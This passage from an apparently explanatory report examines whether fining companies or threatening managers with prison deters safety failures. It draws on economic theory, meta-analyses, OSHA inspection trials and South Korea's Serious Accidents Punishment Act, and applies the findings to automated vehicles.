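| What he keeps on average if he takes care | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| What he keeps on average if he does not | $31,030 | $28,000 |
| His choice | No care | Care |
| Company's average cost per worker, including accidents | $50,000 | $37,000 |

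The worker does better by being careless when only his wages are at risk, but the fine makes taking care the better choice. The company has to pay him more for risking a fine, but it saves much more than that on accidents, so it should welcome the arrangement. The last figure assumes that the state deducts the worker's $100,000 fine from the company's bill for an accident. Without that deduction, the company's cost would be $38,000.

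The state succeeds in this example because it can collect money that the company cannot. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that people facing jail for an unpaid fine will borrow from friends and relatives, while someone who loses a lawsuit may hide his assets. Prison becomes useful when even the largest fine a person could pay is too small to deter him. Both a bus driver and a senior manager whose decision could kill dozens of people are in that position.

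A fine moves money from one person to another, whereas prison uses up public money and the prisoner's working time. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, prison is worthwhile only if the losses it causes society are small enough. If those losses include the prisoner's suffering, the best prison term may be zero.

They also worked out that the company should then pay the harm plus the social cost of prison, minus the employee's fine and his suffering in prison. Suppose that an accident does $10 million of harm, the employee pays a $1 million fine, and his imprisonment costs society $3 million, including $2 million for his own suffering. The company should pay $10 million. The formula deducts the fine and the suffering because the company has already paid for those risks through higher wages.

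One proposed rule would make companies strictly liable but punish employees only for negligence. The price of the product would then include the cost of the accidents it causes, and employees could avoid prison by taking the required care. If courts never made mistakes, the threat of prison would make employees take that care without anyone being imprisoned. The American responsible corporate officer doctrine differs from this proposal because it does not require proof of negligence.

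Polinsky and Shavell were more skeptical of punitive fines on companies. They argued that a company that already pays for all the harm has a strong incentive to control its staff, so a larger fine would mostly raise its prices. They made an exception for companies that sometimes escape liability, which should pay more when caught. That exception covers most of the safety failures for which prison is a serious option, since regulators discover many defects late or not at all.

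### Why the threat of prison may fail

Economists of the Chicago School, which generally favours market incentives, would rather punish the company and let it discipline its staff. A company already supervises its employees and can often dismiss one on suspicion, whereas a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The punishment a company imposes is milder than prison but can be much more certain.

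However, a company can use the same power to discourage caution. Coffee imagined a manager who thinks a criminal conviction would be three times as bad as losing his job. If breaking the law carries a 25% chance of conviction and obeying it carries a 75% chance of dismissal, the two threats are equal. A manager who expects to be replaced if he postpones a launch might therefore risk prison. Coffee concluded that the law has to punish both companies and individuals. If it punished only individuals, large companies could sacrifice middle managers and keep setting the same targets.

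Longer sentences may not deter more, because they can make convictions rarer. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. If a legislature raised a sentence from two years to four, and the chance of conviction fell from 10% to 4% as a result, the expected time in prison would drop from 2.4 months to 1.9.

Whether prison deters also depends on people's attitude to risk. In Becker's model, people who like taking risks respond more to an increase in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the sentence. Coffee cited role-playing experiments in which business people made riskier decisions in small groups than they did alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic. Role-playing is weak evidence about real launches, but it is a reason to doubt that a long but rarely imposed sentence would deter a confident management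 team.

The threat of prison can affect people who have done nothing wrong. This is a stronger objection than the cost of prison places, since few executives would fill them. Suppose a safety engineer thinks she has a one-in-500 chance each year of being wrongly convicted, and that a conviction would be as bad for her as losing $5 million. She would want an extra $10,000 a year to take the job. A large company can afford that, but some good engineers might refuse safety roles at any realistic salary.

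Employees who stay in their jobs may become too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell warned that those who fear a mistaken verdict may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. A company might shelve a braking system that would prevent a hundred deaths and cause two, because the families of the two could identify the managers responsible, while nobody would know which hundred people the system had saved.

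### Companies that would rather not know

Heavier penalties on companies can also backfire by discouraging them from investigating their own staff, as Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. These investigations deter some offences, but they also uncover evidence that prosecutors can use against the company.

Suppose that employees of a company with no internal checks commit 20 offences a year. The authorities discover 10% of them and fine the company $10 million for each, so it pays $20 million. Good internal checks would cut the number of offences to ten, but the authorities would learn of 40% of them, so the company would pay $40 million. Raising the fine to $20 million per offence would increase the extra amount the company pays if it has checks, because it would pay $40 million without them and $80 million with them.

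Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommended high fines with reductions for companies that monitor their staff and report offences. If the fine in the example fell to $3 million for such a company, it would pay $12 million a year instead of $20 million, and the checks would be worthwhile if they cost less than $8 million. The reduction also makes the company's threat to report employees more believable, since they have little reason to fear a report that would ruin the company. Arlen and Kraakman would still fine companies that had done everything required, so that their prices reflected the remaining harm.

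Personal penalties cannot easily replace corporate ones, because prosecutors who want to charge a manager need his messages, which are usually on the company's computers. Arlen (2022), in *Countering Capture*, called individual liability "essential to deterrence" and argued that the threat of corporate prosecution helps prosecutors get evidence against individuals, because companies cooperate to earn a lighter penalty. She doubted that civil regulators would pursue individuals as often on their own, since they can meet many of their goals more easily by reforming the company.

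Even with a company's help, prosecutors may be unable to prove who was at fault. Coffee (2022) suggested imposing non-criminal sanctions on a convicted company's whole senior management team. That would make punishment more certain for each manager, but it would also penalize executives who had opposed the decision that led to the conviction.

### Three failures

Suppose a driving system kills a cyclist because of a software error that no reasonable testing would have found. Threatening engineers with prison cannot prevent this death, because they knew of nothing to fix. It would only make them more expensive to hire. The company should still pay for the harm, so that it keeps looking for better ways to test. The case for personal punishment depends on whether the error was unforeseeable, and jurors who have watched a video of the crash may find it hard to judge what engineers could have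 known beforehand. The more often juries get this wrong, the more a personal offence of negligence would discourage useful work.

A known defect is different because somebody has to decide what to do about it. In the invented taxi crash, the manager could have kept the fleet away from roadworks. If the company could lose its permit over a fatal crash, it probably wants him to do that, but it may not be able to make him. Taking back a $1 million bonus one time in ten would cost him only $100,000 on average. He might also lose his job, but he could find another. The threat of prison could outweigh the rest of the bonus if prosecutors had a good chance of proving that he read the engineer's warning.

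If a company saves $50 million by leaving a defect alone, it has no reason to discipline the manager and may promote him. A larger corporate fine would be the simplest remedy if the company could pay it and the legislature would allow it. Otherwise, the argument for prison is stronger, but a court would still have to distinguish a reckless decision from a reasonable one. A manager with three hundred open warnings has to leave some until later, and a jury would hear mostly about the one that preceded a death.

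The theory supports prison most clearly for lying in a safety report, because the law has to allow worthwhile risks but has no need to allow lies. Lying also weakens every other penalty by making it less likely to be imposed. If regulators would act on a defect half the time after an honest report but only a tenth of the time after a false one, the fine for the defect would have to be five times as large to have the same deterrent effect.

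Honest employees can avoid the offence by telling the truth, so they should need little extra pay for the risk of prison. Arlen and Kraakman similarly distinguished accidents, for which staff expect their employer to compensate them, from deliberate wrongs, for which the employer has no reason to compensate them. The main assumption is that prosecutors can find out who lied. Prosecutors convicted two executives in the Gree case, but nobody at Boeing or Cruise. When twenty people have edited a report, the chance of convicting any one of them may be close to zero, however long the sentence. Britain's nominated individual partly solves this problem, because prosecutors will know in advance whom to charge, though that person may not be the one who lied.

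## What does research show about punishing firms and punishing people?

The evidence is stronger for inspecting firms and publicising their violations than for punishing firms or managers. In American workplaces, inspections have modestly reduced injuries, and press releases about one firm's violations have led nearby firms to improve. The evidence on prison comes mainly from surveys about imaginary offences and from studies of fraud. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares threatening managers with prison to fining their employer for the same safety failure.

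### Two reviews of corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic review of the subject for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social research. The reviewers looked for any study of whether laws, sanctions or regulators' actions reduced offending by companies or by staff acting for them. They accepted laboratory experiments, surveys and analyses of official records. Of the 265 studies that qualified, many did not report the figures the reviewers needed. According to the Justice Department's abstract, the review summarises 106 studies.

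The reviewers calculated 159 effect sizes from these studies to put the different results on a common scale. Because a survey of managers and a state's pollution record measure different things, they grouped the results before averaging them. They grouped them by type of measure, by whether the study looked at individuals, companies or places, and by whether it followed them over time. Most of the 25 resulting averages were based on fewer than ten studies. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result so large. Of those four, two concerned regulatory policy, such as inspections, two concerned combinations of measures, and none concerned punitive sanctions, the category that contains fines, prosecutions and prison.

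The table gives the averages for studies that compared people or companies at one point in time and expressed the result as a correlation. A positive figure means less offending.

| Measure | Whose offending | Effect sizes | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punitive sanctions | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
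| Regulatory policy | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Two years later, most of the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a narrower analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. It found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and even this result varied with the type of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The reviewers recommended a mixture of measures that includes regular inspections with some education or cooperation.

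The 2014 review's evidence for inspections is weaker than its significant result for companies suggests. That result came from a separate group of eight studies that compared companies under different policies. Four of them, from a government audit report and conferences on environmental enforcement, had large positive effects. The other four had effects that were close to zero or negative.

The result for combined measures is also hard to act on. Researchers sometimes merged several measures into one score, for instance by adding together a manager's estimates of the chances of inspection and prosecution. A positive result doesn't show which measure mattered, or whether the combination worked better than its most effective part alone. John Braithwaite, who has long argued for combining persuasion with punishment, called the second review's conclusions credible within the considerable limits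 of the data. But his *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) added that researchers still had to work out which combination to use.

### What "no consistent effect" means

Simpson and colleagues concluded that the evidence "fails to show a consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions". But the evidence also does not establish that punishment has no effect. The average correlation for individuals was 0.03, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.14.

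That range is wide enough that the data are compatible with the threat of prosecution either helping or doing harm. Suppose that half of a large group of managers face that threat, and that half of the whole group break a safety rule. A correlation of 0.14 would mean that 43% of the threatened managers break the rule, compared with 57% of the others, a difference that would please most regulators. A correlation of −0.08 would mean that 54% of the threatened managers break it, compared with 46% of the others, so the threat would be doing harm.

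The average also mixes very different punishments, because the reviewers grouped fines, guilty verdicts and jail sentences together as punitive sanctions. They calculated no separate average for prison. Of the 49 effect sizes in the category, 19 measured individual offending, and several of those concerned tax compliance. Of the 159 effect sizes in the whole review, only about 11 concerned workplace safety and one concerned consumer safety, while 76 concerned pollution and other environmental offences. Some of the reviewers later used the review's data to warn that pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject is itself a problem (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*).

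*Specific Deterrence in a Sample of Offenders Convicted of White-Collar Crimes* (1995), by David Weisburd, Elin Waring and Ellen Chayet, is the most direct test of imprisonment in the review. They followed 742 people convicted in American federal courts for more than ten years. Those who went to prison were about as likely to be arrested again as similar offenders who did not. The study measured only this specific deterrence, not the effect of prison on other executives, which matters more in a case like Gree's.

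Better research might not make punishment look more effective. Among the correlations for individual offending, experiments with punitive sanctions averaged about −0.06, while other studies averaged 0.06. Older studies also tended to find more deterrence than newer ones, perhaps because their methods were weaker. However, experimenters can take a few dollars from volunteers but cannot threaten them with three years in prison, so a null result in the laboratory is poor evidence about prison.

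A later handbook chapter, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), reached similar conclusions. Arrest and imprisonment seemed to work inconsistently, and fines seemed to work only in the short term and only when very high. In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (2020), Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson planned to update the Campbell review with studies published up to 2018. They noted that researchers knew relatively little about whether criminal prosecution works better than civil litigation or regulation. They hoped to finish by August 2021, but no completed update is publicly known.

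### Inspections

The best evidence on safety comes from workplaces that regulators chose to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared each of 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with a similar workplace that had been eligible for inspection but not inspected.

The researchers used difference-in-differences. Suppose that inspected firms go from 10 injuries per 100 workers to 8, while uninspected firms go from 10 to 9. Comparing the inspected firms before and after would credit the inspections with preventing two injuries per 100 workers. But injuries also fell by one at the uninspected firms, perhaps because machines were getting safer everywhere, so the estimated effect of inspection is one injury per 100 workers. The method works only if both groups would have followed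 the same trend without the inspections. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether injuries in the two groups followed parallel trends beforehand.

In California, safety inspections were assigned at random. They cut injuries by 9.4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 18%, and cut the cost of injuries by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close. The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated its evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but were not inspected, so they had to choose a comparison group themselves.

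The same three researchers later studied a programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, used a lottery to choose which of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect. The sample contained 13,251 workplaces, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. This result came from the main analysis, which the researchers had specified in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

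The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), has a larger estimate, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the difference probably comes from the comparison group. Within three years of the lottery, OSHA had inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost it, which makes the winners and losers look more alike. The researchers tried to correct for this in their working paper. An effect between 4% and 9% seems a fair reading.

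Inspections look cheap even on the lower estimate. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on that estimate and $1,400 on the higher one. These figures leave out what employers spent on repairs. OSHA could also have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

### Do inspections need penalties?

An inspector may give a warning or impose a fine, and studies of random inspections measure only the average effect of the two. A 2016 systematic review of occupational health and safety enforcement, by Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, examined 43 studies of workplace regulation. According to AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards, the review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not.

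The Cochrane review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* was more cautious. It concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term, but that the effect of fines and penalties is uncertain. It rated the evidence low or very low quality, partly because there were few randomised trials.

The effect of penalties is hard to measure because inspectors do not impose them at random. They penalise firms with serious violations, and these firms have the most room to improve. Such firms may also have had an unusually bad year and would have returned to normal anyway. If injuries fall faster after a penalty than after a warning, the penalty may have caused only part of the difference.

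Research can also make effective penalties look harmful. Wayne Gray and John Scholz, in *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (1993), studied several thousand large American factories and estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 22% over the following years. But in the figures that Simpson and colleagues extracted from the same paper for their review, penalties are associated with more offending (a correlation of −0.18). This is probably because the review used simple correlations, and dangerous factories receive more penalties.

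Penalties probably help prevent injuries. A manager trying to cut costs has little reason to obey a rule that no one enforces, and most of the studies that follow the same workplaces over time suggest that penalties help. But the penalties in these studies fell on employers, and most were small, so the studies provide no evidence that larger fines, or fines on managers, would have prevented more injuries.

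### Publicity

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever it proposed a penalty above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. This gave the economist Matthew Johnson a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a firm facing a $41,000 penalty had probably behaved much like one facing a $39,000 penalty, but only the first got a press release. If other workplaces near firms just above the cutoff improved more than those near firms just below it, publicity was the likely reason.

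Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that after OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others of the same kind within about three miles had 73% fewer violations (American Economic Association, *Regulation by shaming*, 2020). They also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. At $3,400 each, those inspections would cost about $714,000.

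This is general deterrence, since the firms that improved were not the ones that OSHA had penalised. The finding also shows that the size of a penalty may matter less than who hears about it. Van Rooij and Fine report in *How to Punish a Corporation* that companies are often unaware of major enforcement cases and of how likely or severe punishment is.

Workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who could use bad publicity in negotiations. Where there is no union or local newspaper, a press release might have no effect.

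### Asking managers what they would do

Courts rarely imprison managers for safety failures, so researchers often describe an imaginary offence and ask people how likely they would be to commit it. They randomly vary details, such as the chance of punishment, between versions of the story. People may understate how likely they are to offend, but they should do so equally in every version, which makes the differences between versions more reliable than the answers themselves.

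Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson asked people, mainly business students, whether they would commit offences such as price-fixing and bribery in hypothetical situations. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), they reported that people who thought an offence was seriously wrong said they would not commit it, whatever they stood to gain or lose. The threat of punishment mattered to people with weaker moral objections. This is encouraging for supporters of prison, because the threat seems to influence people whose morals might not stop them.

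A later study of American managers, *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007), found that the threat of legal action affected their willingness to offend only indirectly. The threat changed how unethical they considered the act and what else they expected to suffer if others connected them with it, such as the disapproval of colleagues and family.

Making an act a crime could change behaviour by marking it as wrong, even if few people are prosecuted. But managers also notice when the authorities ignore a crime. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that the law can deter individuals by expressing social condemnation, but only if governments reliably detect and punish most offenders. It also argues that penalties on companies are vital to this deterrence. On this view, prosecuting one middle manager but not his employer would mislead people about who was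 responsible.

Longer prison sentences may add little deterrence. Joseph Ugrin and Marcus Odom tested reactions to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that raised maximum prison terms for accounting fraud. Their *Exploring Sarbanes–Oxley's effect on attitudes* (2010) reported that the prospect of prison made people less willing to commit fraud, but that lengthening an already long sentence made little further difference. This fits the general finding van Rooij and Fine take from research on street crime, that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

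Nobody in these stories risks being fired for missing a launch date. The pressures that lead real managers to ignore a warning are mostly absent, so the experiments may exaggerate how much the law would influence those managers.

### Nursing homes

In a study closer to real decisions, Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the top managers of 410 Australian nursing homes about how likely they thought the authorities were to detect and punish violations, and how much the punishment would hurt. They then compared the answers with how well the homes followed the rules.

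*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) reported little support for the theory that managers weigh expected punishment against gain. The perceived chance of detection made some difference, but the perceived severity of punishment did not. Simpson and colleagues classed it as a study of companies and calculated a correlation of 0.06 from it, with a plausible range of −0.04 to 0.16.

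In *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), Makkai and Braithwaite returned to the same managers and suggested a reason. Threats seemed to improve compliance among calmer managers but to backfire among more emotional ones, who resented them. If these reactions cancel out in an average, a small average effect may hide a strong one in each direction, and it would help a regulator to know which kind of manager it is dealing with.

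The nursing home study is the best available evidence on what real managers believe about safety enforcement, but it has two weaknesses. First, managers who ran bad homes and got away with it may have concluded from that experience that punishment was unlikely. Second, the managers mainly risked losing the home's funding or licence, so the study cannot show how they would have reacted to a serious risk of prison.

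### Cartels

Many countries can imprison people for forming a cartel, in which competitors secretly agree to keep prices high. It is hard to tell whether the threat of prison deters cartels, because nobody knows how many exist. If prosecutors find fewer after a change in the law, the threat may have worked, or the remaining conspirators may have become more careful.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher can see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2011), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had participants play competing firms that could fix prices, with real money at stake. Fines reduced the number of cartels, though the surviving ones charged more. Letting a member escape a fine by reporting the cartel strengthened deterrence, because each member then had to worry that another would report it. The experiment tested fines on simulated firms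 and did not test prison sentences.

Australia made serious cartel conduct a crime in 2009, punishable by up to ten years in prison. *The Deterrent Impact of Cartel Criminalisation* (2012), by Christine Parker and Chris Platania-Phung, used a 2010 public survey to examine how business people viewed the change. It concluded that the possibility of jail was unlikely to add much deterrence by itself. The survey came before Australian prosecutors had brought any criminal cartel case, so it may understate the deterrent effect of a well-publicised conviction.

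### Bankers who could lose their own money

The strongest evidence that personal liability changes real decisions comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose their own wealth if their bank failed. Traditionally, much of a wife's property passed to her husband on marriage, so his creditors could take that too. New state laws protected the property of women who married after a certain date, so two bankers in the same town could have quite different amounts at stake depending on when they married.

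Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared such bankers from 1867 to 1880 in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to break lending rules. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was largest where the wife was rich, which would be hard to explain if bankers who married later were simply younger and bolder.

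The study supports the idea that managers take fewer risks when they bear part of the loss. It offers weaker support for prison, because a failed banker's creditors routinely pursued his property and did not have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The closest modern equivalent would be a rule requiring managers to return pay after a serious failure, whoever was at fault.

### Why better evidence is so hard to get

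Most of these studies count the violations that authorities discovered, and that count can move in the opposite direction from the true number. Suppose companies commit 1,000 violations a year and inspectors find 10% of them. A new law then cuts violations to 800, while extra inspections raise the share discovered to 20%. The official count rises from 100 to 160, so the law appears to have increased violations when it reduced them.

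Asking companies about their own behaviour avoids that problem but creates another, because honest managers may also be the ones who take penalties seriously. In the Campbell review, the average correlation between punishment and compliance by companies was 0.36 when researchers measured punishment through self-reports and 0.07 when they used official records. *Using Meta-Analysis/Systematic Review to Examine Corporate Compliance* (Rorie, 2022) found similar disagreements in parts of the wider research on compliance.

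The United States also has no routine, comprehensive data on whether companies obey the law, according to *Building Better Compliance*. The paper praises the researchers Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin for using existing government records as a substitute. They tentatively concluded that the country does too little to deter corporate crime.

Prison is also too rare to study easily. *Jobs and Punishment* reports that prosecutors charge individuals in only 27% of cases where they reach a leniency agreement with a company, and many of those individuals will never go to prison. Deaths are rare too, at least in any one industry. Suppose an industry has ten fatal failures a year, and a new threat of prison prevents two of them each year. Because the yearly number varies by chance, researchers would need about 35 years of data from before the change and another 35 from after it to have a good chance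 of detecting the effect.

Finally, legislatures usually pass new criminal laws after a disaster, when they may also hire inspectors and when companies are already worried. Difference-in-differences removes these other influences only if they affect the comparison group equally. Research on South Korea's law that made executives criminally liable for workplace deaths has the same problem.

Braithwaite suggested that studies measure harm as well as crime. People care about workplace safety rules because they want fewer injuries, and an injury is harder to overlook than a missing guard on a machine. The studies of random inspections measured harm, which is a large part of why they are more convincing than the other studies.

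### What carries over to automated machinery

The inspection results are the most useful for automated vehicles, although the size of the effect will differ. An OSHA inspector can spot an unguarded press in an afternoon. Finding out that a driving system loses track of pedestrians behind excavators takes test data, computing power and engineers who know what to ask for. But a correction to driving software can protect every car that uses it, while a factory inspection protects one site. A regulator could also examine every developer instead of choosing some at random, because there are so few.

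Inspecting every company would help regulators, but it would leave researchers with no uninspected companies for comparison. Researchers could still test different approaches by choosing at random which software releases get a deeper review, and then comparing crashes per mile. They would need reliable crash reports to do that, which is a good reason to punish companies that falsify them.

Publicity should matter to robotaxi companies, which depend on the trust of passengers and city officials. Cruise's troubles after its 2023 crash are consistent with this. But a fatal robotaxi crash already makes national news, so a regulator's press release would add less publicity than it did for an obscure factory. It might add more for faults in delivery robots or warehouse machines, which few people outside the industry follow. The pressure Johnson found came from organised workers, and passengers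 have no comparable organisation.

The evidence on personal liability comes mostly from organisations smaller than a large carmaker. A nursing-home manager or a New England banker, like the Gree executives, could see most of what went on and change it. At a company with thousands of engineers, threatening the chief executive can work only if it leads her to set up a system for reporting dangerous faults to her, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

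The research on fraud and price-fixing applies best to deliberate concealment. A manager who deletes a near miss from a safety file knows what he is doing, like someone who falsifies accounts, and the experiments suggest that a realistic risk of prison would deter some people in his position. The manager in the invented taxi crash is a harder case, because he lied to no one and may have thought the launch was justified. If he did not think he was committing an offence, he had little reason to consider the penalty.

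## Did deaths fall where executives became criminally liable for them?

South Korea has come closest to testing whether the threat of prison makes workplaces safer. Since January 2022, a chief executive there can go to prison if a worker dies because the company lacked a proper system for managing safety. Deaths barely changed over the next three years at the workplaces the law covered first, and a nationwide study found no significant fall. But courts have jailed very few executives, so the Korean figures reflect the threat of prison more than its regular use. Britain's corporate manslaughter law punishes only organisations, while Australian laws allow prison for company officers. Neither country appears to have a sound before-and-after study of deaths.

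### What the Korean law requires

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) applies to the person who represents a business and has authority over all of it, or who has comparable authority over safety. This is usually the chief executive. She must set up a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, and make sure the company obeys safety laws and government orders. Older laws already punished employers and site managers who left a machine unguarded. Under the new Act, the executive's liability depends on whether she built an organisation that would have noticed the missing guard.

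If a breach of these duties causes a worker's death, the executive faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. A repeat offence within five years can raise the penalty by half. The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won unless it took due care to prevent the violation.

The Act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It expanded to smaller workplaces in January 2024, adding about 837,000 businesses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024). Businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

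A separate chapter sets the same penalties for deaths in "serious civic accidents", in which a defect in a product, a public facility or a public transport vehicle kills or injures people. Public transport vehicles include trains, passenger ships, airliners and some scheduled buses, but not taxis. However, any car counts as a "product", which means any manufactured movable property, and the executive must protect "users or other persons" from defects in its design. If a design defect in a Korean company's self-driving car killed a pedestrian, the company's chief executive could therefore face at least a year in prison.

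An operator that only runs cars it bought would be harder to prosecute, because the product rules apply to businesses that make, sell or distribute the product. A company that supplies only the driving software could argue that software is not movable property. No such case is publicly known. The first prosecution for a civic accident, in 2025, concerned a flooded underpass where 14 people died.

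### Deaths before and after

The labour ministry's count of workers killed in accidents shows little change at the larger workplaces, which the Act covered throughout.

| Workplaces | Deaths in 2022 | Deaths in 2023 | Deaths in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 employees, or construction projects of at least 5 billion won | 256 | 244 | 250 |
| Smaller (the Act covered those with five or more employees from January 2024) | 388 | 354 | 339 |
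| Total | 644 | 598 | 589 |

Deaths fell by 2% at the larger workplaces over the two years and by 13% at the smaller ones. Most of the fall at the smaller workplaces came in 2023, before the Act applied to them. A ministry official made the same point in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, and the ministry declined to credit the Act with that year's improvement.

This series starts in the year the Act took effect, so it cannot show whether deaths fell compared with earlier years. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) has a longer series, in which the rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, or about 6% a year. If that trend had continued, the rate would have fallen another 17% by 2024 without any new law.

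In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee (2026) allowed for such trends by using difference-in-differences to compare covered and uncovered enterprises from 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant nationwide fall in injuries or deaths after the Act took effect. The rate of occupational disease in construction did fall significantly, with an estimate of −0.067 (p ≈ 0.015), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.12 to −0.01.

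The disease result is weak evidence that the Act worked. Many occupational diseases in construction, such as hearing loss and lung damage, take years to develop, so better safety in 2022 is unlikely to have prevented many cases by 2023. The rate could also have fallen because fewer workers claimed compensation or because the authorities accepted fewer claims. When researchers test several outcomes in several industries, one result may look significant by chance.

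The lack of a significant fall in deaths is also not conclusive. With about 250 deaths a year at the covered workplaces and only two years of data after the change, even an ideal comparison would probably miss a fall of less than about a sixth. The smaller, uncovered firms were an imperfect comparison because they knew the Act would reach them in 2024 and may have prepared early. The Act also makes large companies responsible for contractors' workers at sites they control, and small firms employ many of those workers. If safety improved at the uncovered firms for these reasons, the study would understate the Act's effect.

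### The construction slump

Construction deaths, which make up about half of the ministry's count, fell 19%, from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, but the industry was also shrinking. Construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, according to 비즈한국's *3 Years of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*. Jung Jin-woo, a professor of safety engineering quoted there, thought that deaths had not fallen meaningfully, given the slump.

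He may be right, but that depends on how one measures the slump. Construction starts fell by 29% over the two years, more than deaths did. The number of construction workers fell by less than 3%, so deaths per worker dropped by about 17%. Neither measure is ideal, because a building started in 2021 may still have been a dangerous place to work in 2023, and employment figures do not show whether workers had moved from high scaffolding to safer jobs indoors.

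Deaths at the top 20 construction companies did not clearly fall. There were 33 in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, according to figures from a member of parliament reproduced by the law firm Daeryun. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the changes. Still, a deterrent effect should be easiest to see at these companies, because they can afford safety departments and their executives have a lot to lose from a conviction.

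### Did the law fail, or did the authorities barely apply it?

In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, published a count of all 1,252 cases under the Act. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reported that 917 of them, or 73%, were still unresolved. Courts had suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, compared with 36.5% in criminal cases generally, and acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1%. The average fine was 72.8 million won (about $55,000).

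The pattern has continued. By June 2026, trial courts had ruled on 228 defendants, including companies, according to court data in 장 (2026), *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 '집행유예'*. They sentenced 107 people to prison but suspended all but nine of those sentences. Only five of the 16 district courts that had decided such cases had imposed an unsuspended prison sentence. Company fines in final cases averaged 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum.

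One of the suspended sentences went to the former head of SPL, a bakery company where a worker in her twenties died in October 2022 after a mixing machine caught her. The machine had no interlock, a device that stops it when someone opens the cover. An appeal court upheld the sentence.

The comparison with ordinary crime makes the courts look more lenient than they were. Most executives have no criminal record and did not intend to hurt anyone, and they have often compensated the family. Judges in many countries suspend sentences in such cases. A suspended sentence is still a punishment, because it leaves the executive with a conviction and the risk of prison after another offence.

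Even so, few executives had much reason to expect prison. Courts had imposed nine unsuspended sentences by mid-2026, fewer than one for every hundred cases the Research Service had counted a year earlier. Punishment was rarer still during the period that Park and colleagues studied. The first executive to go to prison, the head of Hankook Steel, received a one-year sentence in April 2023, so the study mostly measured how companies reacted to the threat of prison before any executive had been imprisoned.

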